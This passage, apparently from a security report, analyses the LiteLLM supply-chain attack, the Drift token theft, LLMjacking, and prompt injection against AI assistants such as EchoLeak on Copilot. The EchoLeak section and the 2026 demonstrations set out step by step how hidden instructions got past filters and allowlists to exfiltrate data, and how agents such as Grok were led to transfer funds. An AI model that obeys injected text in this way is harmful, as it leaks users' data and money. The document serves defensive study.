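The attacker used the owner's token to steal tokens from two engineers and then pointed the release pipeline at a malicious copy of LiteLLM. Normally a release also needs approval from a special account that works only on one physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed this rule that week to publish fixes faster, so any engineer could approve a release that another had started. The attacker started it as one engineer and approved it as the other. Wang points out that the owner's token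 would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway, much as a Global Administrator at Stryker could have created a second Global Administrator. But that would have left more conspicuous traces.

The malicious version went out at about 11:40 UTC. LiteLLM noticed shortly before 13:00, and PyPI had stopped offering it by 13:23. The last copies elsewhere remained available until 14:20, partly because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could delete them. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites the security firm Wiz's count of about 49,000 downloads. Within hours the attacker was testing stolen cloud accounts to see which AI models those accounts could run. By 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

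### Fixed versions and a waiting period

The simplest defence is to pin every library to a version the company has already tested, so that the installer accepts no other. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM's installations in March fetched the newest version. Companies that ran the official LiteLLM gateway package escaped that attack because the package used pinned versions. If LiteLLM had also pinned Trivy in its own pipeline, the malicious scanner would probably never have run there.

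Specifying a version number doesn't always protect users, since the attackers moved old version labels of the Trivy add-on to new code. Aqua Security therefore advises users to specify the code's hash instead. The pipeline then won't run an altered add-on, because its hash doesn't match.

A company that uses fixed versions and never updates them keeps every old flaw, and agents such as those in ARTEX are good at finding such flaws. As a compromise, PyPI suggests a waiting period in which the installer ignores any release less than, say, three days old, except for updates that repair known flaws. Both attacks on LiteLLM lasted less than three hours, so a three-day wait would have blocked them.

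Waiting to install a new release works partly because other users install it sooner and may discover an attack. McMahon found the March attack by installing the new version the day it came out, and if everyone had waited, the alarm might have come three days later. But waiting would still help if everyone did it, because security researchers scan new releases without relying on them for business.

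LiteLLM now gives fixes for its most dangerous flaws to some organisations privately before releasing them publicly, because a public fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. This protects those organisations, but everyone else keeps running the flawed software while more people learn about the flaw.

### Publishing keys and signatures

LiteLLM's publishing keys in March had no expiry date, so the stolen keys still worked when the attackers used them to upload to PyPI, up to five days after the malicious Trivy release. PyPI's Trusted Publishers system instead gives the pipeline a new, short-lived credential for each release. A credential stolen on 19 March would have been useless on the 24th. LiteLLM and Telnyx both adopted the system after the attacks, and Akamai (2026) credits it with greatly reducing the risk of unauthorised releases at Telnyx.

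Malware running during publication could still use a short-lived credential, so keeping the credential away from the vulnerability scanner helps more. Dholakia and Jaff admit that all the steps in their old pipeline shared one environment, so the scanner could read the keys for publishing software. This failure of least privilege is probably common, because a shared environment is easier to set up.

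A signed build carries a mathematical proof of which pipeline or key produced it. Signing would have exposed the tampered versions in March, because the attackers uploaded them without using LiteLLM's pipeline and could not have produced the right signature. It would have protected customers only if their installers checked for that signature and refused software without it.

Signatures didn't help in October because LiteLLM's own pipeline built and signed the malicious version. A signature can show where software came from, but not whether whoever controlled the pipeline was authorized to. Since November, LiteLLM has signed releases without a permanently stored key. This leaves no stored key to steal, but someone who takes over the pipeline could probably still use it to sign a malicious release.

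### Replacing every leaked key

Both attacks depended on credentials that should already have been revoked. If Aqua had replaced all of Trivy's credentials on 1 March, the attackers would have lost the access they used on 19 March, and LiteLLM would very likely not have been compromised. The October attacker would have needed another way in if LiteLLM had cancelled one master key in May. Revoking these credentials would have disrupted both attacks earlier than any other measure.

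Replacing keys is harder than it sounds, because a pipeline may hold dozens of them, some of which can be used to create others, and replacing one without warning can stop a product from working. People also tend to think the problem is over once they have deleted the file that leaked. In October LiteLLM took the drastic step of cancelling every token for every internal system and supplier, including those it had no reason to think the attacker had reached.

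A quicker precaution is to test the old key afterwards. If someone at LiteLLM had tried to log in with the master key on 28 May, the login would have worked, and the company would have known that the job wasn't finished. The test takes a minute, and an automatic check could repeat it for every key on the list.

### Knowing what the company runs

Many companies used LiteLLM without having chosen it, because it is often installed as part of other software, such as a kit for building AI agents. A manager at such a company might read about the attack in the news and see no reason to act.

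An inventory of AI components lists the models, libraries, connected tools and data suppliers a system depends on, with their versions and the keys each can reach. It helps when a company has to find out in a few hours whether it installed a bad version and which keys to replace first, though it wouldn't have stopped the attackers from publishing those versions. In March, LiteLLM published programs that search a company's build records for the two versions, which suggests that many users had no quicker way to check.

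An inventory could also have stopped the attack one step earlier. Aqua published its warning about Trivy on 20 March, four days before the attackers used LiteLLM's keys. With an inventory that linked Trivy to those keys, LiteLLM's staff would have known what to replace, provided that someone had read the warning and acted on it over the weekend.

A case in which LiteLLM was unaffected shows the benefit more clearly. In May attackers published a malicious version of the French AI company Mistral's library, along with more than 170 other packages. LiteLLM can send questions to Mistral's models, so its users had reason to worry. But LiteLLM could tell them that it contacts Mistral directly and doesn't install that library anywhere, so they needed to act only if they had installed it themselves.

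## Drift and hijacked AI accounts: stolen keys to company systems

In August 2025, attackers used access tokens stolen from Drift, a sales chatbot, to copy records from companies that had connected it to Salesforce, software that many firms use to store customer data. They did not attack or trick the chatbot's model. Other criminals use stolen keys to run AI models and leave the victim with the bill, which in one case came to almost $1 million.

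### What the chatbot's token could do

Drift, a chatbot owned by the sales software firm Salesloft, answers questions from visitors to a company's website. If someone from a hospital asks about prices, Drift can check whether the hospital is already a customer and save the visitor's details for a salesperson. Many companies keep these records in Salesforce, so Drift needs access to their Salesforce accounts.

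An administrator sets up the connection once, by logging in to Salesforce with a password and usually a one-time code, then approving it. Salesforce then issues Drift two tokens under a common standard called OAuth. The access token gives Drift access to the records for a limited time. Drift uses the refresh token to get a new access token whenever the old one expires, so the chatbot can keep working without anyone logging in again.

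Passwords and login codes didn't help because Salesforce had checked them when the administrator approved the connection, and the thieves copied the tokens afterwards. The physical security keys that CISA recommended after the Stryker attack wouldn't have helped either, because a program that presents a valid token skips the login page.

Salesloft stored the tokens in its own cloud. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) points out that anyone who broke into that cloud could get into the customers' Salesforce records. Most customers probably thought of Drift as just another approved app.

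### From a GitHub account to customers' data

Salesloft hired Google's security firm Mandiant, which traced the attack to Salesloft's GitHub account. An intruder had access to that account from March to June 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* quotes the company's statement that the intruder downloaded material, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. The intruder also explored the Salesloft and Drift systems, then entered Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the customers' tokens.

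In September 2025 CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into either GitHub or the Amazon environment. SpecterOps infers that Salesloft kept keys to its cloud in GitHub, which would explain how the intruder moved from GitHub to Amazon.

Google's own account, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), reports that the attackers exported large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce systems from 8 August until at least 18 August. Some of their commands counted the customer accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases in a system, presumably to see what was worth taking.

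Google concluded that the attackers mainly wanted more keys. They searched the copied data for passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud, and tokens for Snowflake, a service companies use to store and analyse data. Support cases can contain such keys, because a customer whose software won't connect may paste one into a message asking for help. Cloudflare, an internet security company, said it had found 104 of its own access tokens in the data taken from its Salesforce system. It replaced them all and reported no sign of misuse.

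The attackers deleted their export jobs to hide what they had done, but Salesforce's logs survived, so victims could still look for evidence of what the attackers had taken.

According to SecurityWeek, Salesloft said the thefts did not result from a weakness in Drift. Google said much the same about Salesforce's core platform. Both statements may be true, but customers were still exposed. The tokens worked as designed, and Salesloft had kept them where an intruder could copy them.

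### How many companies lost data

The usual figure of more than 700 victims comes from Google, which described these organisations to The Hacker News (2025) as "potentially impacted". By September only 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them, according to a later report in The Hacker News (2025). The true number is probably between the two, since some of the 700 may have connected Drift without losing anything, while others may have lost data and not disclosed it.

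SQ Magazine lists Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Google among the victims. Google denies this and says it was never a Drift customer. It did find that the attackers used Drift tokens on 9 August to read email in a very small number of its customers' accounts, which may explain the confusion.

The attackers' identity is also unclear. Google tracks them as UNC6395. The security firm Field Effect writes that Google linked the thefts to a group probably based in China, but Google's advisory names no country. ShinyHunters, an extortion group, claimed responsibility. The choice of data doesn't show who was responsible, because passwords are useful to both spies and criminals.

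### Running AI on someone else's account

A stolen cloud key may also give access to AI models. The security firm Sysdig coined the word "LLMjacking" for the use of cloud-hosted language models through stolen credentials or exposed access points. Researchers published the first documented cases in 2024.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in September, includes a more ambitious case. According to *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026), the attacker found an exposed GitHub access token and used it to get into the victim's cloud account, then switched on AI services, installed software for accessing the models and started extra computers. The attacker then asked for a higher limit on graphics processors, the chips that run AI models. SiliconANGLE dates the case to April and reports that the attacker got high-performance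 processors running at the victim's expense.

A company doesn't need to use AI to become a victim. In November Google published a second report, *The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026), based on break-ins that Mandiant had investigated. In several of them, the victim had never activated the AI services that the attackers used, according to *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026).

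An intruder can also get past some of the provider's checks. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a May 2026 attack by someone with a long-lasting key to a company's cloud account. The intruder's first attempts to use a model failed, partly because nobody had filled in a required form about the intended use. The intruder then created a temporary session with full administrator rights and apparently used it to submit the form. After that, the intruder sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the service began limiting them.

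Most of those requests varied widely in length and went to many models, so CrowdStrike concluded that they probably came from the intruder's customers. Google also found this trade, and its investigators call gateways that pool stolen accounts and resell access to them "LLM Mixers". One sold unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month while a victim company ran up almost $1 million in charges. If that gateway had 1,000 customers, it would have collected $60,000 a month, a small fraction of the victim's charges. The sellers can charge so little because they don't pay for the models.

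Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, reports that some criminals now specialise in breaking into accounts and others in reselling them. Some of the keys in circulation were stolen through tampered software such as LiteLLM. Demand has also grown, and Mitchell reports that the average black-market price of AI-related accounts more than doubled in 2026.

State-linked groups may use a victim's computers for a different reason, to hide their use of AI. eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* reports that Google suspects UNC6508, a group linked to China, of installing a freely downloadable model inside cloud systems it had broken into. The company that runs a commercial model may notice a spy's questions, but nobody outside the victim's cloud sees the questions put to a model running there.

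### How the bill grows

The tokens on an AI bill are word fragments, and those the model generates usually cost more than those it receives. The prices and message lengths in the following bill are invented for illustration, but the number of requests comes from one of Google's cases, in which an attacker made more than 500,000 in under eight hours.

| | Tokens per request | Tokens in 500,000 requests | Price per million tokens | Cost |
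|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text the model reads | 10,000 | 5 billion | $5 | $25,000 |
| Text the model writes | 1,000 | 500 million | $25 | $12,500 |
| Total | 11,000 | 5.5 billion | | $37,500 |

At the same rate, a full day would cost $112,500. Google reports real charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, so the invented figures are at least the right order of magnitude. If each request were a tenth as long, the same number of requests would cost $3,750 in eight hours, and a company might not notice until the monthly invoice.

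Sugue describes an attacker who kept creating and deleting short-lived accounts while checking the victim's billing page to see how much the activity was costing. Business Standard (2026) distinguishes ordinary hijacking from "cost harvesting", in which an attacker deliberately generates enough AI activity to hurt the victim financially. The invoice looks the same in both cases, so a victim may never learn which kind of attack occurred.

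Stolen accounts also put other companies at risk, because buyers can use the models to attack them. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, said that securing these accounts would also protect others from "a deluge of cheap, autonomous attacks". Amazon found ARTEX users who had spent stolen AI credit on finding more keys, which suggests that such attacks are already happening.

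### Thousands of credentials in under six hours

Google's September report also describes criminals who used AI agents to collect keys in bulk. After breaking into a company's cloud account, they gave an AI coding chatbot a prompt and a set of written instructions. The agents planned and built a system that scanned for weak points and gathered credentials, then ran it with little human help. When something failed, they found and fixed the error. They also kept changing the internet addresses they worked from.

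Within six hours they had compromised thousands of third-party credentials. CyberInsider reports that the traffic came from the first victim's cloud, so it looked to other companies like traffic from a legitimate business. A company that blocks only addresses with a bad reputation would probably have let it through.

Google's researchers considered the agents' speed and independence new, but not their techniques. The number of compromised credentials is a poor measure of the damage, since some may no longer have worked and one company may have owned hundreds of them. The time the agents took matters more. In The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026), Hultquist predicts that criminals will favour attacks "that are faster than we can respond to".

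Replacing the keys takes much longer than stealing them. If the agents took 3,000 keys and it takes ten minutes to replace each one and check that nothing has broken, the work takes 500 hours. A company can prepare by making each key less useful to a thief and by knowing how to cancel it.

### Tokens that expire sooner and open less

The attackers stole Drift's refresh tokens as well as its access tokens, so they could have obtained new access tokens even if the stolen ones had expired sooner. Refresh tokens need an expiry date too, after which an administrator has to approve the connection again.

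A company with 60 connected apps that renews each app's approval every 90 days has to handle about 240 renewals a year. If someone forgets to renew the chatbot's approval, it stops saving sales leads until someone notices. People who approve that many requests may also stop reading them. It would be better to require frequent renewal only for apps that can reach sensitive records.

Limiting what a token can access may do more good. A sales chatbot needs to find a customer's name and add new contacts, but it rarely needs the text of old support cases. If Drift's token had not given access to those cases, the thieves would still have got the customer list, but far fewer passwords. The limit becomes inconvenient if the company later wants the chatbot to answer questions about orders, which it can't read. Someone then has to decide whether the new feature justifies the extra access.

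A company can also accept a token only from the supplier's known internet addresses. Okta, which sells login software, said that attackers tried to use a stolen Drift token against its Salesforce system and failed because of such a restriction. The restriction would probably have worked at other companies too, since 18 of the 20 attacker addresses that Google published belonged to Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. However, the connection breaks whenever the supplier moves to new addresses without warning. The restriction also fails if the thief sends requests from inside the supplier's own cloud.

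### A named owner for every non-human account

A non-human account belongs to a program, such as a chatbot, a backup service or an AI agent. Companies tend to lose track of these accounts because no employee uses them to log in. When an employee leaves, their manager closes their accounts, but a chatbot that the marketing department tried for a month may keep its access for years.

CrowdStrike recommends an inventory of AI applications, model connections, keys, service accounts and graphics processors. Each account on the list should have an owner who can say what it is for and periodically confirm whether the company still needs it. If nobody can explain why an account exists, the company should disable it before deleting it, because forgotten accounts sometimes run essential systems such as payroll.

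The rule also makes some attacks easier to spot. An attacker who creates short-lived accounts to avoid detection won't usually register an owner for them, so the company can block any account without one. Programmers will dislike this because they often create temporary accounts for an afternoon's test. A one-minute form should be enough for a test account. If registration takes a week, people will borrow each other's keys, and the company will know less than before about who is using its systems.

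### Spending limits and services switched off

Google's November report recommends measures including spending caps and a separate quota for each model. The attacker in the example bill was spending about $4,700 an hour, so a hard cap of $2,000 a day would have stopped the requests after about 26 minutes.

The company has to check that its spending limit stops the service, because a budget warning may only send an email. Charges can also take hours to appear in a cloud provider's billing system, and the attacker in the example could have spent tens of thousands of dollars by then. Limits on the number of requests work sooner. In the case CrowdStrike described, one such limit ended the flood after two minutes.

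A hard spending limit blocks real customers as well as thieves, so if a company's customer-service chatbot suddenly becomes popular, the limit will cut its users off. Separate limits for each key reduce the problem, because a test program can have a limit of $50 a day while the public chatbot has a much higher one. The company also needs someone with the authority to raise a limit at the weekend.

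Companies can also switch off AI services they don't use and let only a few administrators turn them on. Developers then have to ask before they try a new model. An intruder with full administrator rights could undo the setting, and the intruder in CrowdStrike's case probably would have, but the change should raise an alarm. Google says companies should treat any unauthorised activation of AI services as a critical security incident.

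### Alerts when an app exports too much

A program's activity is usually more regular than a person's, which makes unusual behaviour easier to detect. Suppose Drift normally reads 300 customer records a day at one company. An alert set at 3,000 would not go off on an ordinary busy day, but a thief trying to copy 500,000 records would trigger it after taking 0.6% of them. Larsen and colleagues advised Drift's customers to check the Salesforce logs for unusual activity by the account that Drift used. A company that had automated this check could have learned of the theft on the first day.

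False alarms are the main problem. A yearly clean-up of customer records can look like a theft, and staff who receive twenty such alerts a week will stop investigating them. The alert also comes too late if nobody reads it until morning. For an app that never needs to export in bulk, the company can block large exports and let the owner lift the block for a planned job.

Companies should also store fewer passwords and keys in their customer records. Google advised victims to search their Salesforce data for passwords and keys, and to cancel any they found. A company can run the same search every week, before any theft. Customers will then need a safer way to send keys to support staff, which will annoy those who are used to pasting them into a message.

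### Cancelling access at every supplier

Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce on 20 August, twelve days after the thefts began. That ended access to Salesforce through Drift at every affected company at once, much faster than if hundreds of administrators had to act separately. But Drift also connected to other services, and Salesloft had said at first that customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the attackers had also stolen email tokens, which they had used 19 days earlier, and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

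A customer could have acted sooner with a list of every service connected to Drift and instructions for cancelling each token. When the first warning came, the safest response was to cancel all the tokens and investigate afterwards. The customer also had to cancel any other keys the thieves might have found in the exported records, at Amazon, Snowflake or wherever else those keys worked, because replacing the tokens at Salesloft did not disable them.

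Suppliers can make it easier to cut off an app by offering one button that cancels every token they have issued to it. Customers should test the button once or twice a year on an unimportant app, because it may leave some connections open.

Revoking access quickly interrupts business even when the alarm is false. Salesforce also disabled its connections with Salesloft's other products until 7 September, and Drift stayed offline after that. Sales teams that relied on Drift had to answer website visitors themselves or lose their enquiries. That disruption is tolerable for a sales chatbot, and most companies could cancel its access on suspicion alone. Cutting off a service that takes payments or sends prescriptions is harder, so the company should arrange a manual substitute in advance.

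## EchoLeak, 2025: an email that could make an office assistant leak files

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could get private data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams, by emailing one of its users. Copilot could read the user's files and would follow instructions hidden in the email. The attack, which Aim named EchoLeak, therefore required only an email address, whereas the Drift thieves had needed stolen tokens. Microsoft fixed the flaw before Aim published it and said that no customers were affected.

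### Why models confuse data with instructions

Prompt injection works because a model receives its instructions and the material it reads as a single sequence of text. The model predicts one token at a time, and nothing in this process marks some tokens as instructions and others as data.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who asks an AI model whether each CV meets the requirements for a job. One candidate's CV contains hidden text instructing the model to approve it. The recruiter sees an ordinary CV, but the model also reads the hidden text and may follow the instruction.

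The title refers to an older attack, in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own commands separately from what users type, so that the database never treats a user's text as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent protection and may never get one. Developers can train a model to give priority to its owner's instructions, or mark outside text as data. Both make attacks on the model harder, but it can still follow instructions in the outside text by mistake.

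Aim's co-founder, Adir Gruss, was more hopeful. He told Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, that a new design could separate trusted instructions from untrusted data more clearly, either in the models or in the applications around them. Until such a design works reliably, companies have to assume some injections will get through.

In a prompt injection like EchoLeak, the user is the victim and has done nothing unusual. People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to break its own rules, as the hackers who used Claude Code did in 2025.

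### How the email got data out

When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches the employee's mailbox, files and Teams chats for relevant passages and gives them to the model. Outsiders can't log in to Copilot, but they can email text to a mailbox that it searches. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how Aim's researchers got past a series of safeguards.

1. The email had to pass a filter that looks for injected instructions. The researchers worded it as if they were writing to the human recipient and never mentioned AI, so the filter let it through.
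2. The employee later asked Copilot about something at work, and the search returned the email along with internal documents. The researchers had made this more likely by covering many common office topics in one long message.
3. The email's instructions led Copilot to choose the most sensitive information it had in front of it and put that information in the web address of an image. Copilot normally removed outside links from its answers, but it failed to recognise one way of writing them.
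4. The employee's screen loaded the image automatically, which sent out the address with the secret inside it. Microsoft allowed images only from approved addresses. One of those belonged to a Teams service that would fetch material from anywhere, so it passed the request on to the researchers' server.

The email also told Copilot not to mention it as a source. At most, the employee would have seen a broken image in the answer.

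Accounts differ on what set off the attack. Goldman reports that Copilot scanned emails in the background and acted on them. In Aim's own technical account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), the attack begins when the user asks Copilot a question, and Reddy and Gujral describe it the same way. The technical accounts are more convincing. "Zero-click" therefore means that the victim didn't have to open the email or click on anything, but did have to use Copilot, a condition that gave little protection to someone who used it all day.

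The attack could reach only the material Copilot was using at that moment: the conversation, the documents it had fetched and a few details such as the names of the user and the organisation. It could not have copied hundreds of thousands of records at once, as an app with Drift's access might. But if an executive had just asked Copilot about a planned merger, the attack could have leaked documents about the merger.

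### The fix, and whether anyone was harmed

Microsoft gave the flaw, listed publicly as CVE-2025-32711, a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, or critical. The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, or high, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both rated it as exploitable over the internet without an account or any help from the victim. The scores measure how dangerous the flaw could be and are not evidence that anyone used it.

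Aim reported the problem in January. Microsoft tried to fix it in April, found related problems in May and finished the repair on its own servers that month. Aim waited until 11 June to publish. Gruss told Goldman that five months was very long for such a repair, and that it took so long partly because Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain a new kind of flaw to them.

The fix protected all customers at once because they didn't have to install anything, whereas NotPetya could still spread through companies that hadn't installed Microsoft's earlier patch. But customers could do little to protect themselves until the fix arrived. Ravia wrote that, as far as Aim knew, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive only that Copilot's default settings had left most organisations at risk.

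Microsoft thanked Aim for reporting the issue "before our customers were impacted", and Aim knew of no victims either. Microsoft runs the servers, so it was best placed to look for signs of an attack, but it didn't explain in its statement how it checked. The flaw had also existed for some time before anyone looked for it. Still, probably nobody exploited it, since Aim's team needed about three months of work on Copilot to find it.

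Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists 14 products in which researchers had found similar leaks before EchoLeak, beginning with ChatGPT in April 2023. Reddy and Gujral therefore overstate when they call EchoLeak the first case in which someone used prompt injection to take data from an AI product in real use. Ravia makes the narrower and more defensible claim that in earlier attacks either the user had to point the chatbot at a hostile page or the attacker could get only certain kinds of data.

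### Three conditions for a leak

Simon Willison, a programmer who was among those who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, argues that an AI system can leak data in this way when it has three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to text that outsiders can write
- a way to send data out

The machine parts maker's sales assistant has all three, since it reads the company's sales files, reads emails from customers and sends mail. So do many other useful office assistants. Stolen text can also leave through an image, a link or a web search, which are less obvious than email, because each can carry a few words in a web address.

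Removing any one of the three abilities prevents the leak. An assistant that can't read company files or incoming mail isn't much use in an office, so suppliers usually restrict its ability to send data out. Willison found that suppliers had fixed almost all the reported leaks, usually by this method.

A restriction on outgoing traffic fails if an attacker can receive data through an approved address. EchoLeak sent data out through a Microsoft service that was on the approved list. In September 2025, researchers at the firm Noma Security disclosed a similar problem in Agentforce, Salesforce's product for building AI agents. They entered instructions in a web form for potential customers, and the agent read them when an employee asked about the supposed customer. Salesforce's list still included a domain whose registration had expired, so the researchers registered it and received the data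 there.

The data may also leave through servers the company doesn't monitor. In a 2025 demonstration called ShadowLeak, a crafted email got ChatGPT's research agent to search a Gmail inbox and send what it found to an outside address. The request came from the agent's servers, so a company that monitored only its own network and laptops might not have detected it.

In June 2026 OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which limits the outgoing requests an attacker could use to collect data. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the mode makes ChatGPT less useful in some ways and is meant for people at higher risk. Willison welcomed the mode but pointed out that it implies the default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker. Lockdown Mode doesn't stop a prompt injection from making an answer wrong.

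The three conditions apply only to leaks. If a poorly restricted agent can delete files or make payments, an attacker can cause harm with hostile text alone, without access to private data or a way to send it out.

### Demonstrations on company agents in 2026

Researchers have kept finding ways to get data out of AI assistants. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes the first three demonstrations in the table, and SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) describes the fourth.

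| Month | Product | How the data could leave |
|---|---|---|
| January | Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work | The agent uploaded files to the attacker's own account at Anthropic, whose address was on the approved list |
| May | Microsoft Copilot Cowork | The agent emailed the user, and images in the message sent data out when the user opened it |
| July | Claude's ordinary chat | The model followed a series of links that spelled out the user's details letter by letter |
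| August | Grok, xAI's assistant | The model put the user's data in a web address, following instructions it had decrypted itself |

All four are researchers' demonstrations, and none is evidence of a crime. They show that closing one route doesn't close the others. In the July case, Anthropic had limited which addresses Claude could visit, but the researcher Ayush Paul used an exception for links on pages Claude had already opened. Paul obtained a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic, which said it had already found the problem itself, then removed the exception.

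In the attack on Grok, the attacker encrypts the instructions and puts them on a web page with the key, so a filter that scans the page finds only scrambled text. Grok decrypts it while trying to summarise the page. The researcher's firm, Adversa, reported the attack to xAI in June, but it still worked when journalists wrote about it in August. A similar attack that week got Microsoft 365 Copilot to leak a password.

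Some attacks on assistants look much like prompt injection but need a different fix. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes how another browser extension could fake a user's click and make Claude's Chrome extension read the user's email and calendar. Claude's extension never checked that the click was real, a software mistake that ordinary programming can correct. Microsoft has fixed at least two other flaws in Copilot that could disclose data. It describes one of them, CVE-2026-42824, in much the same words it used for EchoLeak, but doesn't say whether hidden instructions were involved.

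### What criminals have done so far

The clearest loss came on 4 May 2026, when someone posted a message in Morse code on the social network X and got two AI agents, Grok and Bankrbot, to transfer 3 billion units of a minor cryptocurrency called DRB. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values them at $150,000 to $200,000. A developer of the Bankr service said that 80% of the money had been returned, according to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, which would leave $30,000 to $40,000 missing at OECD's valuation.

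The sum is small for a cryptocurrency theft, but how Grok got a wallet should worry businesses. Bankr automatically creates one for every X account that interacts with it, so an AI agent can gain the power to spend money without anyone deciding to give it that power. CryptoSlate also points out that the recovery depended on people intervening after the transfer, whereas a spending limit set beforehand could have reduced the loss.

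Criminals have also tried to fool AI systems that review content. In March 2026 Unit 42 reported a scam web page with hidden instructions meant to get it past an AI system that checks advertisements. This was the first such attempt Unit 42 had seen.

Others sell programs that hide instructions in emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes advertisements for them on criminal forums in 2026, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. Some calendars add an invitation before the recipient has accepted it, and an assistant may then read it while summarising the day's meetings. Proofpoint doubts that all of these programs work. In one PDF, the seller had hidden the text where an AI system might never read it.

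Proofpoint sells email security, so it has an interest in warning about such tools, but it also writes that criminals have moved to attacking AI systems less than many security leaders expected. It says this is because tricking people still works well, and adds that most of what companies hear about prompt injection comes from researchers.

Google reached a similar conclusion from different evidence. In April 2026 it reported on a search of a public archive that stores 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. Its researchers looked for typical phrases, had the Gemini model sort the results and then checked them by hand. They found many pranks and attempts to make AI assistants recommend a business. A few pages tried to steal data or delete files, but most of these looked like experiments and were unlikely to work. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it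 started small, so the percentage is not very informative. The search also excluded most social media and all private email, and an attack like EchoLeak would arrive by private email.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares these results with those of the security firm Forcepoint. Neither team found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, but Forcepoint found the same templates on several websites, which suggests that some people are sharing tools.

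The public record contains many demonstrations, one well-documented theft of money and little sign that criminals have stolen company files this way. But companies could have lost data without knowing it, because a victim of EchoLeak would have seen a broken image and a victim of ShadowLeak might have seen nothing.

### How often leading models are fooled

In November 2026 the security firm PromptArmor published *FrontierBreach*, a test of 22 models. PromptArmor took realistic office tasks from an existing benchmark, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, and added attacks modelled on ones its researchers had found in real products. An attack might aim to steal data, install ransomware or change a system without permission. The table gives some of the results.

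| Model | Developer | Attacks that succeeded | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 15.2% | ±5.1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

The choice of model clearly matters, although the margins of error overlap too much to rank models with similar scores near the top. A newer model isn't always safer, so a company that updates its model should test it again. Grok 4.7 was vulnerable to 33.3% of the attacks, far fewer than Grok 4.5, but Kimi K3.1 Pro did worse than the older Kimi K3, at 31.4%.

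PromptArmor sells security services and set out to find attacks that work on the strongest models. Its figures measure how often a skilled attacker's best attempts succeed against a model, and an average malicious email would probably succeed much less often.

Anthropic reported a much better result from a test it commissioned from Trajectory Labs. In July 2026, the firm tried 72 scenarios against Claude Code that it had not shown to Anthropic. The agent was running in "auto mode", which blocks actions it classifies as dangerous without asking the user each time. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

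Both tests included Opus 5. PromptArmor's attacks fooled it 10.0% of the time, and Trajectory Labs' never did. Auto mode may explain the difference, but so may the attacks, which were different, or the tasks, which were office work in one test and programming in the other. A company that uses Opus 5 to read its mail can't assume that a result from Claude Code applies to that work.

The true success rate could also be above zero, even though all 720 attempts failed. If it were 0.4%, 720 independent attempts would all fail about one time in 18. These attempts were probably less informative than independent ones, because they were ten tries at each of 72 scenarios, and a model that resists an attack once is likely to resist it again.

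Willison wanted more independent confirmation. For instance, an agent could install a malicious package by following normal-looking instructions in a software project, and he couldn't see how any version of auto mode would catch that. The tampered versions of LiteLLM illustrate the difficulty because they came from the usual source under the usual name.

Asking a person to approve each action may be worse. Anthropic also reported a study in which 1,053 paid developers reviewed an agent's permission requests, one of which was for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the developers refused it. Anthropic calculated that auto mode would have blocked 89% of those commands.

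### Why a low rate can be too high

If an attack works 0.5% of the time, the chance that 1,000 independent attempts all fail is 0.995^1,000, or about 0.7%. The attacker has about a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once and can expect about five successes.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 10 attempts | In 100 | In 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
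| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% |
| 2.4% | 21.6% | 91.2% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65.1% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
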